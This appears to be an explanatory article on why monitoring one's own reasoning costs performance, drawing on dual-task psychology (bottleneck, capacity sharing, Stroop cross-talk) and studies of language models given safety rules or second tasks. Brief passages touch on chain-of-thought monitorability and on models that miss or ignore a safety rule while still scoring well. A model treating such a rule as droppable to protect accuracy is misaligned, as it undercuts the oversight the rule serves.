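# Why monitoring one's own reasoning costs performance, in people and in language models

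## What self-monitoring is and how its cost is measured

Self-monitoring means watching one's own thinking while using it for a task. Psychologists study it as part of metacognition (roughly, thinking about thinking), a term AI researchers have applied since about 2023 to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Self-monitoring seems to impair performance. People who have to observe, describe or restrict their thoughts while solving a problem often solve it more slowly or less well, and language models that must meet added requirements while reasoning often get more answers wrong.

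A self-monitoring constraint requires whoever is solving a problem to also watch, report on or restrict the content of their own reasoning. For example, a person working out from a dozen clues which of five neighbours owns the fish might be told to make sure that none of their thoughts strays to food. A language model solving a maths problem might be told to check its working against a safety rule, such as that nothing in it would help anyone build a weapon. Neither instruction changes the problem, and both problems can be solved without going near the forbidden subject. But each solver now has a second task, which is to check their reasoning on the first.

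The person uses executive control to follow the rule. Executive control is the set of mental processes that direct attention, hold goals in mind and override habitual responses. *Executive Functions Can Be Improved in Preschoolers Through Systematic Playing* follows the usual division into inhibitory control, cognitive flexibility and working memory. Working memory is the limited store that keeps information available while it is being used. It has to hold both the half-finished deductions from the puzzle and the rule about food.

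A language model's nearest equivalent to that store is text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text it writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on hard enough problems the chain of thought has to serve as working memory, because in the standard language model design, any long enough series of steps that depend on earlier ones must pass through the written text at some point.

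### Monitoring and control

Most later work takes its vocabulary from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides thinking into two levels. The object-level does the work (remembering a name, solving the puzzle), and the meta-level holds a model of how that work is going. Nelson and Narens compare the flows between them to the two ends of a telephone handset. Monitoring is the listening end, where information travels up and changes the meta-level's model. Control is the speaking end, where instructions travel down to start, continue or stop the work. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. Control by itself returns no information about the object-level, so a system needs monitoring as a separate component to steer its work sensibly.

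Nelson and Narens treated people's monitoring of their own minds as imperfect, and one of their results shows why. They told students to keep studying each item until they were sure of recalling it, but the students then recalled 49% of the items. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extended the framework from memory to reasoning and reached a similar view. They argue that people regulate their time and effort by feelings of certainty, which rest on cues that are not always reliable.

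Research on language models uses these terms more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), notes that "metacognition" often means little more than a model reviewing and revising its output. Some studies do separate monitoring from control, and find that a model can have one without much of the other. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) found that four small models acted on stated confidence but barely detected their own errors. The models stated their confidence after every step of a maths solution, which is self-monitoring in the strict sense. At the step where a solution first went wrong, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. When Theron changed the stated confidence at that step from 95% to 10%, the models repaired the solution more often, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points.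 The same low rating on a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning, and cut the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, asked 20 models to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Eight withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. Five kept nearly every answer. Cacioli describes those five as consistent with monitoring without control, but the experiment can't distinguish this from a model being unable to tell which of its answers were wrong. It also can't show how much monitoring reduces performance, because the models made the choice after they had finished reasoning.

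### Three demands that are easy to confuse

"Monitor your reasoning" can mean at least three things. One is watching for a kind of content. For example, someone solving a puzzle may think about food but has to notice when it happens. This is close to pure monitoring. Nelson and Narens use the word "spylike" for a mechanism that gathers information but has no power to act on it.

Self-monitoring can also mean reporting, where the solver says aloud what they are thinking or rates their confidence at each step, as Theron's models did. The solver must then produce a report as well as monitor, and producing it takes time and may itself change the thinking. Psychologists call such a change reactivity.

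It can also mean keeping content out, so that the solver must not think about food at all. This requires control, because the solver has to notice any stray thought and then stop it or steer away from it. Psychologists count this as inhibition, the same family of processes that stops a person from blurting out a remark.

A safety rule for a language model can make any of these demands, and its wording often doesn't make clear which. "Check your reasoning for dangerous content" calls for watching, "state at each step whether the content is safe" for reporting, and "do not reason about dangerous content" for exclusion. A result about one demand may not hold for the others. When an external monitor, a separate system that reads the reasoning or the answer, does the checking, the model has none of these extra tasks.

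### The monitoring cost

The monitoring cost is the performance lost on the main task when someone adds a self-monitoring constraint. For accuracy the definition is a subtraction:

monitoring cost = accuracy on the task alone − accuracy with the added demand

Performance with and without self-monitoring must be measured under the same limit on time or tokens. Otherwise, if monitoring makes someone take twice as long to solve the same number of puzzles, their score won't show the slowdown.

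Suppose a model solves 88% of a set of maths problems normally and 82% when it must also monitor its reasoning. Its accuracy has fallen by 6 percentage points. Its correct answers have fallen by about 7%, from 88 to 82 per hundred problems, and its errors have risen by 50%, from 12 to 18. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one of them can be misled about the size of the effect.

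Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) problems alone and then with a second task. On maths, the models averaged 88.3% alone, 85.1% with extra arithmetic and 82.2% when they also had to count keywords. Holding three words in memory had no measurable effect on maths (88.5%), but it lowered accuracy on analogy puzzles from 45.0% to 38.5%. This 6.5-point loss is close to the 6.1 points lost to counting in maths. It amounts to 14% of the models' correct answers on the analogies but only 12% more errors, because they were already getting most of them wrong.

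Gupta and colleagues ran a dual-task experiment, which compares performance on a task done alone with performance on it alongside a second task. None of their second tasks required a model to inspect its own reasoning, so they measured how much a second task lowers performance in general. Most of the evidence on language models is of this sort or concerns added constraints such as formatting rules. This evidence applies to self-monitoring only to the extent that self-monitoring affects performance as other extra work does. Whether it does is disputed, since the loss might come from a central bottleneck (a processing stage that can handle only one task at a time) or from a safety tax (reasoning accuracy that a model loses when developers train it to be safer).

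### Where the cost can appear

Accuracy is the most obvious measure of how self-monitoring affects performance, followed by time for people and tokens for models. People under no deadline can often stay accurate by slowing down, and a model can do so by writing more. An experimenter who records only accuracy will then report that monitoring did not hurt performance.

A third possibility is that the model maintains its performance on the main task but fails at the monitoring. In Theron's experiment, confidence dropped visibly, by ten points or more, at 8.7% of the first errors in one model and at 1.6% or fewer in the other three. Even the 8.7% overstates how often that model detected an error, because its confidence also dropped that far at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The same thing happens with constraints in general. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that OpenAI's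 o4-mini obeyed a formatting instruction 86% of the time when given only that instruction and 67% of the time when the prompt also contained five arithmetic problems. For a safety rule, these missed detections matter most, because a model that ignores the rule entirely has no monitoring cost and can still score very well in maths.

The hardest effect to detect is a switch to a less demanding strategy. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes this switch in human readers, who relied more on plausibility and less on grammar when they had a second task. Their accuracy was 6.4 points lower on implausible sentences (of the type "the man bit the dog") than on plausible ones, compared with a gap of 2.5 points when they only had to read. The switch would have gone almost unnoticed if the test had included only plausible sentences.

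Reasoning models can also take a shortcut by checking their work less. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports that models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when a problem was surrounded by irrelevant material, such as stretches of Shakespeare or an earlier unrelated problem. In one model examined closely, putting Shakespeare before the problem made the first candidate answer come only about 12% sooner, but shortened the reasoning after that answer, where a model double-checks, by 36%. The effect on accuracy varied. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned 74% less on a set of hard science questions after an unrelated problem, and its accuracy fell by less than a point, while Qwen3.5-27B reasoned 43% less on olympiad maths after the Shakespeare and lost nearly 7 points. Because two runs with the same token limit may use very different amounts of it, a fair comparison should give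 the tokens used as well as the tokens allowed.

### Why the prompts must be equally long

In that last experiment, the Shakespeare gave the models more text to read but no second task or rule to follow. Adding a safety rule also adds text. If the extra text lowers performance by itself, anyone who simply compares performance before and after adding the rule will mistake that loss for an effect of monitoring.

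Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated the effect of length by padding problems with blank space. With 7,500 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems, although Gemini gained almost 8. The models are older, and the padding was far longer than any safety rule would be. But Rodionov and colleagues found that one model's reasoning became 18% shorter after they added only a few hundred irrelevant tokens, and a detailed policy can easily be that long.

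*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems they have already solved, with self-evident constraints added. These are instructions that the model's unconstrained correct answer already satisfied. Accuracy starts at 100% by construction. With the constraints, Qwen3-32B fell to 91.3% on maths. As a control, Qi and colleagues also reworded the original problems to the same length without adding any constraint, and the model scored 95.5%. So 4.5 of the 8.7 points were lost without any constraint, which leaves 4.2 attributable to the constraints. Qi and colleagues call the loss from rewording negligible, which seems generous for this model. The description fits GLM-Z1-32B better, since it lost 2 points with rewording and a further 8 with the constraints. Some loss from rewording is expected when researchers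 keep only the problems a model got right, because a few of those successes were luck.

Mittal's most striking figure fails for a related reason. The paper's abstract gives a fall in o4-mini's maths accuracy from 93% to 27% under a formatting constraint. But the 93% is for one problem without the constraint, and the 27% is for three problems with it. One problem with the constraint gives 86%, a loss of about 7 points. (With five problems the model recovered to 54%, so something other than load was probably at work in the 27%.)

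*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) shows how careful controls can change a result. Dai and Fan measured the longest row of identical symbols a model could count exactly, first alone and then while it did a second task. As a control, they added undemanding text of matched length, such as a grid puzzle with the answer printed beside it. This filler alone moved the limit to between 0.90 and 1.03 of its normal value. When Claude Sonnet 5 also had to follow a chain of pointers, the limit dropped to 0.67, well below the filler range. Another second task had seemed to lower the limit by 36% and 28% in single runs on two models, but that loss vanished when Dai and Fan ran the test five times and compared it with the controls. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 counted about as well as with filler but got the second task right only 65% of the time, so part of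 the performance loss was in the second task. These experiments tested second tasks, not self-monitoring. For a safety rule, the matching control would be a passage of the same length and tone with no instruction to check anything.

### Where people and models differ

A person who checks their thoughts for food while solving the puzzle has to do both in the same small working memory, and can write down or say only a fraction of what passes through it. A language model can write its monitoring into the same text as its reasoning, such as a line of algebra followed by a line on whether the algebra breaks the rule, and it can usually write more if it needs to. Monitoring might therefore make a model use more tokens where it would make a person commit more errors, though text also has limits as a memory. Dai and Fan point out that text can hold any running value that has a name and that the model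 can find again, which isn't true of a count of identical symbols. Rodionov and colleagues also found that a model may write less even when it has room to write more.

Whatever a model writes about its reasoning also becomes part of the input for its next step. A person can ignore a passing doubt, but in Theron's experiment a written doubt changed what the models did next, whether it was true or false.

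## The view that monitoring and reasoning compete for a limited capacity

The simplest explanation of why monitoring impairs performance is that thinking draws on a limited capacity. A person who checks whether they are thinking about food while working out who owns the fish has less capacity left for the puzzle, so they take longer or make mistakes. On this view, it makes little difference that the check concerns the person's own reasoning. Keeping a phone number in mind should impair performance just as much if it uses the same amount of capacity.

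Psychologists who hold this view disagree about what is limited. Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, describes a single limited supply of mental effort that people divide among their tasks. The supply grows when a task gets harder, but not by enough to cover the extra demand. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, argues for a central bottleneck, meaning that while one task is using certain mental operations, any other task that needs them has to wait. Tombu and Jolicoeur (2003), in *A Central Capacity Sharing Model of Dual-Task Performance*, also put the limit in these central operations, but propose that two tasks can use them at once, each at reduced speed.

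Pashler concedes that a divisible supply of capacity fits everyday experience well. Drivers hold conversations without trouble until the traffic gets heavy, and then they talk less. If capacity is divisible, a person could monitor their thoughts lightly all the time and reason slightly more slowly throughout. With a bottleneck, each check would interrupt the reasoning, and the loss in performance would depend on the number and length of the checks.

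### The bottleneck model

Psychologists test these ideas with tasks so simple that they can time the stages. For example, a person might press a key to show whether a tone was high or low, then name a letter that appears shortly after the tone. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer they usually take to name it. Pashler reports this slowing even when people respond with the voice and a foot, so the cause can't be interference between two fingers. Surprise doesn't explain the slowing either, because it persists when the gap between tone and letter is the same on every trial, and it nearly disappears when people don't have to respond to the first stimulus.

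In the bottleneck model each task has three stages. The person perceives the stimulus in stage A, chooses a response in stage B and produces it in stage C. Stages A and C can overlap with anything in the other task, but only one task at a time can be in stage B. Call the tone task 1 and the letter task 2, and let the letter appear S milliseconds after the tone. The person finishes choosing a key A1 + B1 after the tone, which is A1 + B1 − S after the letter. They finish perceiving the letter A2 after it appears. They can't start choosing what to say until both of these have happened, so

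time to name the letter = max(A1 + B1 − S, A2) + B2 + C2

where "max" means the larger of the two values.

Suppose the stages take 100, 200 and 100 milliseconds in both tasks, so that either task alone takes 400. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person cannot start choosing a response to the letter until 250 milliseconds after it appears, and they name it 550 milliseconds after it appears. If the gap is 300 milliseconds, they have just finished choosing the key when the letter appears, and naming it takes the normal 400. At any gap below 200 milliseconds, each millisecond taken off the gap adds one to the response time for the letter. Pashler reports that real response times often come close to this one-for-one increase.

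The model also predicts, more oddly, that some delays slow the response at the long gap but not at the short one. If the letter is faint and takes 80 milliseconds longer to perceive, the person names it at 480 milliseconds instead of 400 at the long gap. At the short gap they still name it at 550, because they would have spent those 80 milliseconds waiting anyway. If the letter is clear but the rule is awkward, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, and choosing takes 60 milliseconds longer, the response comes 60 milliseconds later at both gaps. Pashler compares stage B to a bank with one teller. A customer can fill in a deposit slip slowly while queuing and leave no later, but extra time at the counter delays them.

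Experiments have found both patterns. Faint stimuli slowed people less when the gap between stimuli was short. When McCann and Johnston scrambled the rule that linked shapes to keys, people took about 60 milliseconds longer whatever the gap. In another experiment that Pashler reviews, people answered the first stimulus with three keypresses instead of one. This took them 489 milliseconds longer, but their spoken response to the second stimulus came only 64 milliseconds later. So choosing a response delays the other task, but producing it mostly doesn't.

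### Which kinds of monitoring would have to queue

Pashler's evidence suggests that the bottleneck covers more than choosing a response. Retrieving something from memory also has to wait until the bottleneck is clear, and so apparently does mentally rotating a shape or comparing two nearly equal widths. Recognising a familiar sight or searching a display for a known target doesn't have to wait. This suggests that some self-monitoring might barely slow reasoning. Noticing the word "bread" among one's thoughts resembles searching for a known target. Judging whether a step in a chemistry problem would help someone build a weapon requires memory and comparison, so it should delay the reasoning. This is an extrapolation, because the people in these experiments searched screens, not their own thoughts.

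The "go/no-go" task comes closer to self-monitoring, because monitoring usually ends in doing nothing. In this task a person presses a key if, say, an A appears, and otherwise does not respond. Researchers in the 1960s followed it with a second task that always needed a choice. People were slower at the choice even after a stimulus that called for no action, though less so than after a keypress. Some people slowed down about as much after doing nothing as after pressing the key, others hardly slowed at all, and these differences held up over several sessions. A check that finds nothing wrong may therefore still delay reasoning, at least in some people. Pashler suggests that the people who slowed down might have been preparing the keypress in advance and then having to cancel it.

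### Sharing instead of queueing

Tombu and Jolicoeur's model predicts the same response time as the bottleneck model for the letter, but a slower one for the tone. In the example with the 50-millisecond gap, suppose each task gets half of the central capacity whenever both need it. The tone task has all the capacity for the first 50 milliseconds of its central stage, until the person has perceived the letter. Its remaining 150 milliseconds of work take 300 at half speed, so the person presses the key 550 milliseconds after the tone instead of 400. When the tone's central stage ends, the letter's needs only 50 milliseconds more at full speed. The person names the letter 550 milliseconds after it appeared, the same as if its central stage had started only after the tone's had finished.

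| Gap between tone and letter | Queueing: tone | Queueing: letter | Equal sharing: tone | Equal sharing: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 400 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| 150 ms | 400 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 300 ms | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Queueing is the special case in which the tone task keeps all the capacity until it is finished. The speed of the response to the tone should therefore show whether the tasks are queueing or sharing capacity, but the evidence is mixed. Pashler says that a short gap often leaves this response about as fast as before but sometimes slows it. People who could share capacity between two tasks might still choose to do them in turn if the tasks would disrupt each other. Practice can also shrink the delay.

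The distinction matters most under a deadline. Someone who queues the tasks finishes one and neglects the other, so they might solve the puzzle but fail to notice a thought about food, while someone who shares capacity between the tasks may run out of time on both. Neither model explains errors when there is plenty of time. The tone and the letter need 400 milliseconds of central processing in total, however the person divides it, so anyone willing to wait should get both right. To explain wrong answers, the capacity view needs the further assumption that information is lost during processing, for example when a half-finished deduction drops out of working memory.

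### Syllogisms under a memory load

In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), De Neys tested whether filling people's working memory makes them reason worse. In the study, 308 first-year psychology students judged whether the conclusions of eight syllogisms followed from their premises. In four of them, logic conflicted with belief. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk, though nobody believes they can. In the other four, logic and belief agreed. For example, if fruits and hamburgers can both be eaten, it doesn't follow that hamburgers are fruit, and nobody believes they are.

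Some of the students had to remember a pattern of dots while they reasoned. They saw the pattern in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds before each syllogism and reproduced it after answering. One group saw three dots in a horizontal line, which is easy to remember. Another saw four dots in a more complex pattern, which earlier research had found to need executive control. The remaining students saw no dots. De Neys had measured everyone's working memory beforehand by having them do sums while remembering a list of words.

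The four-dot pattern reduced accuracy on the conflict problems and had no measurable effect on the others. Among the third of students with the largest working memories, accuracy on conflict problems was 13% lower with the four dots than with none. It was 16% lower in the middle third and 22% lower in the bottom third. The students put about 89% of the dots in the right place, so they had not ignored them.

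De Neys explains the pattern by supposing that people have two ways of answering. They can answer from belief, which is quick and takes little effort, or reason logically, which is slower and requires executive control both to hold back the answer from belief and to work out the correct one. When people also have to remember dots, they have less control to spare and rely on belief more often. This doesn't reduce their accuracy when belief and logic lead to the same answer.

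This is good evidence for a general limit, because dots in a grid have almost nothing in common with whales or hamburgers. The two probably interfered because they needed the same mental resources. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, but they were in the direction a capacity view predicts, with the largest loss among the people who had the least spare capacity.

A student who abandoned logic and went by belief would still get all four no-conflict problems right, so the stable score on them doesn't show that the load left logical reasoning intact. De Neys argues that the dots can't merely have stopped people from taking in the premises, because that would have hurt the no-conflict problems too. But a student can tell that hamburgers aren't fruit by reading only the conclusion. The load may therefore have disrupted students' reading of the premises, their ability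 to hold back belief, or their logical reasoning.

Conflict problems are also harder to begin with. Robison and Unsworth (2016) found in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* that people were slower and less accurate on them. The dots might therefore have hurt performance on any equally hard problem, even one without a tempting wrong answer.

Remembering the dot pattern was a second task, and none of these students had to monitor their own reasoning. If self-monitoring uses the same executive control as remembering dots, it should reduce accuracy most on problems where a tempting answer is wrong. A safety rule tested only on problems with obvious solutions could then seem to have almost no effect on performance.

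### Adding a second task to language models

The trials by Gupta and colleagues come closest to repeating this kind of experiment on language models. They wrote 200 problems of each of three kinds: arithmetic word problems, five-step chains in which the model had to connect the last item to the first, and analogies with a hidden rule about symbols. The prompt placed each target problem among several others and repeated its question at the end. The second task came before the problems. The model had to remember the words "TIGER, RED, JULY", count how often "the" appeared, or multiply 34 by 26 without showing any working, and give the result with its answer.

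| Accuracy (%) | Alone | With memory | With counting | With arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, five models | 88.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| Maths, without Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| Chains, five models | 97.2 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Analogies, five models | 45.0 | 38.5 | 40.8 | 38.6 |

The averages for maths understate the loss, because one of the five models improved. Llama 3.1 8B solved 58.5% of the maths problems with no second task, 73.0% when it also had to remember the words and 70.0% when it also had to multiply. The memory task lowered the other four models' average score by 3.4 points, though it looks harmless in the five-model average. Multiplying lowered their score by 6.9 points, about as much as counting did, but in the five-model average the drop looks only half as large.

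Llama's gains are too large to be noise, and the capacity view can't explain them, since extra work should never leave more capacity for the main task. The extra instruction probably changed how the model approached the problem. It may have done the same in the other models, so some of their losses may have nothing to do with capacity.

Another reason for doubt is that the second tasks may not have overlapped with the problem at all. A student who sees a dot pattern for less than a second has to remember it throughout the syllogism, whereas the words "TIGER, RED, JULY" stayed in the prompt, where the model could look them up. The model could also finish the maths problem before starting the multiplication, since the instructions asked for the product only at the end. The memory task still lowered accuracy on analogies, and a full memory store is a poor explanation for that because the model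 didn't need to store anything.

Gupta and colleagues scored only the main problem, so the results don't show whether the models did the second tasks properly. They also didn't compare the second tasks with harmless text of the same length, though the extra instructions were only a sentence or two, so length is unlikely to explain much. Conflicting instructions could explain more, because the standard prompt told the model to answer only the final question and ignore any earlier ones, while the second task asked for something else as well.

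The effect also appears in larger models and on realistic problems. Gupta and colleagues also asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a question about a legal contract or a scientific paper. On average, the models answered less well when they also had to answer questions about other documents, though the size of the loss varied.

### Separating the extra work from the extra clutter

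Emura and Sugawara's *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* includes the control missing from those trials. They split up addition problems and put the pieces between the words of a sentence, so a model read text like "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". It then had to say whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. The model solved the sums and answered the question in one condition, and in another it read the same jumbled text but was told to ignore the sums. Any difference between the conditions comes from having to do the arithmetic, not from the numbers interrupting the sentence.

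The experiment covered seven models. In GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums reduced accuracy on implausible sentences more than ignoring them did, for most sentence types. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, stayed close to 100% throughout, so the effect on them was small. In the other four models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3), accuracy generally fell about as much when they ignored the sums as when they solved them. For those four, the extra text in the prompt explains the loss about as well as limited capacity does.

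The three affected models made the most errors on sentences whose main words, taken in order, describe something sensible. "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" becomes "bartender blend cocktail" if a reader skips the small words. Like the students who fell back on belief, these models seem to have fallen back on what usually happens. They also made the most errors when the sums had 30-digit numbers, as one would expect if harder sums used up more of a limited capacity.

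But the instructions for solving the sums told the models to put the quality of the arithmetic ahead of the question about the sentence, and the instructions for ignoring the sums did not. Some of the loss may therefore come from the models following that instruction. In Kahneman's terms, the model would be dividing its effort as instructed, but a model with capacity to spare might also take less care over a question it has been told matters less.

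The human readers in the same experiment lost accuracy on both kinds of sentence when sums were added. With sentences alone, they answered 95% of questions correctly for plausible sentences and 92% for implausible ones. These scores fell to 88% and 84% with sums to ignore, and to 82% and 75% with sums to solve. The mere presence of sums therefore accounted for about half of the total loss. These figures come from only 14 of the 33 participants, and Emura and Sugawara did not run statistical tests on so few. They had excluded people who did badly at the sums or at the sentences alone. Those who found the combination hardest were probably among the people excluded, so the real loss could be larger.

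### A test that measured capacity first

Dai and Fan designed their symbol-counting test more carefully. Before combining two tasks, they measured a model's limit on each task alone, and for most combinations they set the second task at 60% of that limit. They also scored both tasks.

Claude Sonnet 5 showed the clearest loss, with the pointer chain (a list in which each entry gives the next one to read). It managed 62 to 64 symbols in all five runs, compared with about 95 without the chain. It followed the chain correctly every time, so it hadn't protected one task by neglecting the other. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no clear loss with the pointer chain. Its count fell from 357 to 291 when it had to apply a recolouring rule to a grid of digits, but it also fell to 324 with undemanding text of similar length, and the runs varied too much to distinguish the two results.

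A single pool of capacity does not easily explain the results for Claude Sonnet 5. The grid rule was much harder for the model than the pointer chain, and the model often got it wrong. If both tasks drew on the same pool as counting, the grid rule should have reduced the count more. It lowered the count by only 11%, about as much as undemanding text did, while the pointer chain lowered it by a third. The model may have given counting priority over the grid rule but not over the pointer chain. However, an explanation that allows priorities to change for each pair of tasks could fit almost any result.

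Dai and Fan don't claim to have found a shared resource, and write that their evidence "does not distinguish one from other forms of dual-task interference". They also tried the experiment on three smaller models with freely available weights, but these solved at most 7% of the grid and row problems even at the chosen loads, so Dai and Fan concluded that it could not answer the question. In one of these models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the undemanding text alone cut the count almost in half.

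### What a model could run short of

"Capacity" means something fairly definite in people, because psychologists can measure a person's working memory on one task and use it to predict performance on another. Language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of steps called layers and use a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier text. Several things in this design could run out, and monitoring would reduce performance in different ways depending on which one did.

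In a language model, one candidate for the limited capacity is the computation available for each token. A standard transformer does about the same amount of work on every token, however hard the problem is, and has no equivalent of the extra effort that Kahneman thought people could summon. If a model has to advance its reasoning and silently judge it before writing the next word, the same layers have to do both. Another candidate is attention. Each attention head divides a fixed total of weight across the earlier text, so putting weight on a safety rule leaves less for the problem. But a large model has many heads and could use different ones for different jobs, so attention needn't run short.

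Text is also limited, and writing it is something like a true bottleneck. A model can work on many things at once inside its layers, but it writes one token at a time, so written checks and written reasoning have to take turns. Suppose a problem needs 900 tokens of reasoning and the model adds a 20-token check after every 60. The 15 checks add 300 tokens. With a limit of 1,200 tokens, the model can still finish, and monitoring only adds time and expense. With a limit of 1,000, it runs out after 760 tokens of reasoning and probably gets the problem wrong. The bottleneck model predicts the same pattern in people, with monitoring causing delays at first and errors only under a deadline. The token limit therefore matters as much as the difficulty of the check.

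Whether writing relieves the load depends on what the model has to keep track of. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with their reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning didn't help the typical model count identical symbols, even though it used 224 times as many tokens. It did help 12 of 13 models keep track of objects that swap places, and the typical gain was more than fourfold. A model can write down where an object is and look it up later, but it can't do that with a count of identical symbols.

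Most safety checks are like the objects, because a model can write "nothing dangerous so far" and refer back to it. A rule against gradually assembling something dangerous may be more like the count, because each step adds a little and no single line shows the total. If so, writing more would help less with that rule than with most checks, though nobody has tested this directly.

The counting failures don't seem to come from a store filling up either, because part of the problem was in using the information rather than holding it. Dai and Fan examined the internal activity of six models and found that, beyond the length the models could count, the early layers still carried a weakened signal of how many symbols there were. The later layers failed to turn that signal into a correct answer.

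There is also some evidence against a single general pool of capacity. Gupta and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt carried an extra burden, such as irrelevant problems, scrambled sentences or a second task. The classifier detected irrelevant problems almost perfectly even when they were left out of its training, but it detected second tasks no better than chance when those were left out. After only four pairs of examples, it detected second tasks almost perfectly too. This suggests that a second task leaves a clear trace in the model's activity, but a different one from other burdens. The classifier used only activity from when the model was reading the prompt, so a common limit might still appear once the model starts to write.

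### Why a second task is not yet self-monitoring

A self-monitoring constraint differs from the second tasks above because it depends on the main task's reasoning at every point. The dots, the sums and the pointer chain would have been the same if the person or model had been solving a different problem or none. With self-monitoring, there is nothing to check until the solver has had a thought, and the check changes with each new one.

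This could make self-monitoring interfere less with reasoning than an unrelated task of the same difficulty. The solver has already taken in the material, so there is no second set of symbols to read and no sum to keep separate from the puzzle. A model checking its own algebra for dangerous content will usually find nothing remotely relevant, and the check may take very little processing. It could also make self-monitoring interfere more, because the monitoring allows no pauses. The person remembering dots can stop thinking about them for a few seconds while finishing a deduction, but someone who stops watching their thoughts for that long has failed to follow the rule. The solver therefore can't fit the monitoring around the hard parts of the problem.

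If limited capacity fully explains why monitoring lowers performance, the drop should depend on how demanding a check is and not on what is checked. This prediction would distinguish the capacity view from its rivals. An experimenter could test it by having a model solve maths problems while looking for forbidden content, either in its own working or in an unrelated passage of the same length and difficulty. Performance on the problems should fall equally in both cases. A larger drop when the model checks its own working would mean that attending to one's own reasoning has an effect that limited capacity doesn't explain.

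## The view that the cost comes from using the same representations twice

Some pairs of tasks are much harder to combine than others, even when they use the same senses and movements. *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* (Musslick, Saxe and colleagues) describes a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Shaffer in which people heard one stream of words and saw another. With a little practice, they could repeat the words they heard while typing the words they saw. When they had to type what they heard and read aloud what they saw, they could barely do it even after long practice. Both pairs of tasks used the ears, eyes, voice and hands, and reading aloud normally takes adults almost no effort, so a limit on general capacity doesn't easily explain why the second pair was so much harder.

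Musslick and colleagues explain the difference by what the brain has to represent. A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as the sound of the word "bread". Repeating speech requires only the sounds of words, and copying text requires only their spellings. But taking dictation means turning sounds into spellings, and reading aloud means turning spellings into sounds. Doing both at once therefore requires representing the sounds and spellings of two different words, and the same neurons can't hold the patterns for both words at the same time. Researchers call this interference cross-talk.

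On this view, people fail at doing two tasks at once because the tasks need the same representations for different purposes, not because a general resource runs out. Executive control prevents cross-talk by letting only one such task run at a time. Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014), in *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, compare the brain to a railway. The more directly the tracks connect places, the more often they cross, and the signals have to hold some trains back. Similarly, executive control holds tasks back because they share representations, but someone who looked only at the control could mistake this for a shortage of control itself.

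Feng and colleagues add that the part of the brain most involved in control has about three billion neurons, so a shortage of processing capacity there would be surprising. The argument is weak because a large region can still contain a bottleneck.

### The Stroop task and its network model

The simplest example of cross-talk is the Stroop task, in which a person sees the name of a colour printed in coloured ink. When people name the ink, they are slower if the word GREEN appears in red than if a row of Xs does, and faster if the word is RED. When they read the word, the ink makes no difference, even if they see the colour 400 milliseconds before the word. This suggests that the asymmetry isn't just due to the word reaching the response first because people read words faster than they name colours.

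Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a small neural network to explain these results. One pathway runs from units for ink colours, through a middle layer, to units for the spoken answers "red" and "green". Another runs from units for written words to the same two answers. The network was trained on word reading about ten times as often as on colour naming, so the word pathway became stronger and the network outputs the word by default.

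Two more units represent the instructions "name the colour" and "read the word". They carry no information about which colour or word is present, but make one pathway more responsive than the other. A unit in the middle layer with total input x has

activity = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This curve is steepest at x = 0 and almost flat at x = −4. The instruction to name colours raises the resting input of the colour pathway to 0 and leaves that of the word pathway at about −4. An extra input of 2 then raises activity from 0.50 to 0.88 in the colour pathway, but only from 0.02 to 0.12 in the word pathway. That small increase in the word pathway is enough for the word GREEN to slow the answer "red".

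In this network, control is just the adjustment of responsiveness, and its supply is not limited. Both instruction units can be active at once, and the two pathways then send different answers to the same output units.

Pathways that cross can help each other instead of interfering. Cohen and colleagues note that this happens when the two pathways produce similar patterns where they meet, as when the word RED is printed in red ink.

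### Counting the tasks that can run together

Suppose the network also learns to press a different button for each word. It now has three tasks. Colour naming links colours to speech, word reading links words to speech, and button pressing links words to hand movements.

Musslick and colleagues draw each task as a line from an input to an output. Two tasks interfere if their lines share an end, or if a third task runs from the input of one to the output of the other. The largest set of tasks in which no two interfere is called the maximum independent set, and its size is the number of tasks the network can do at once.

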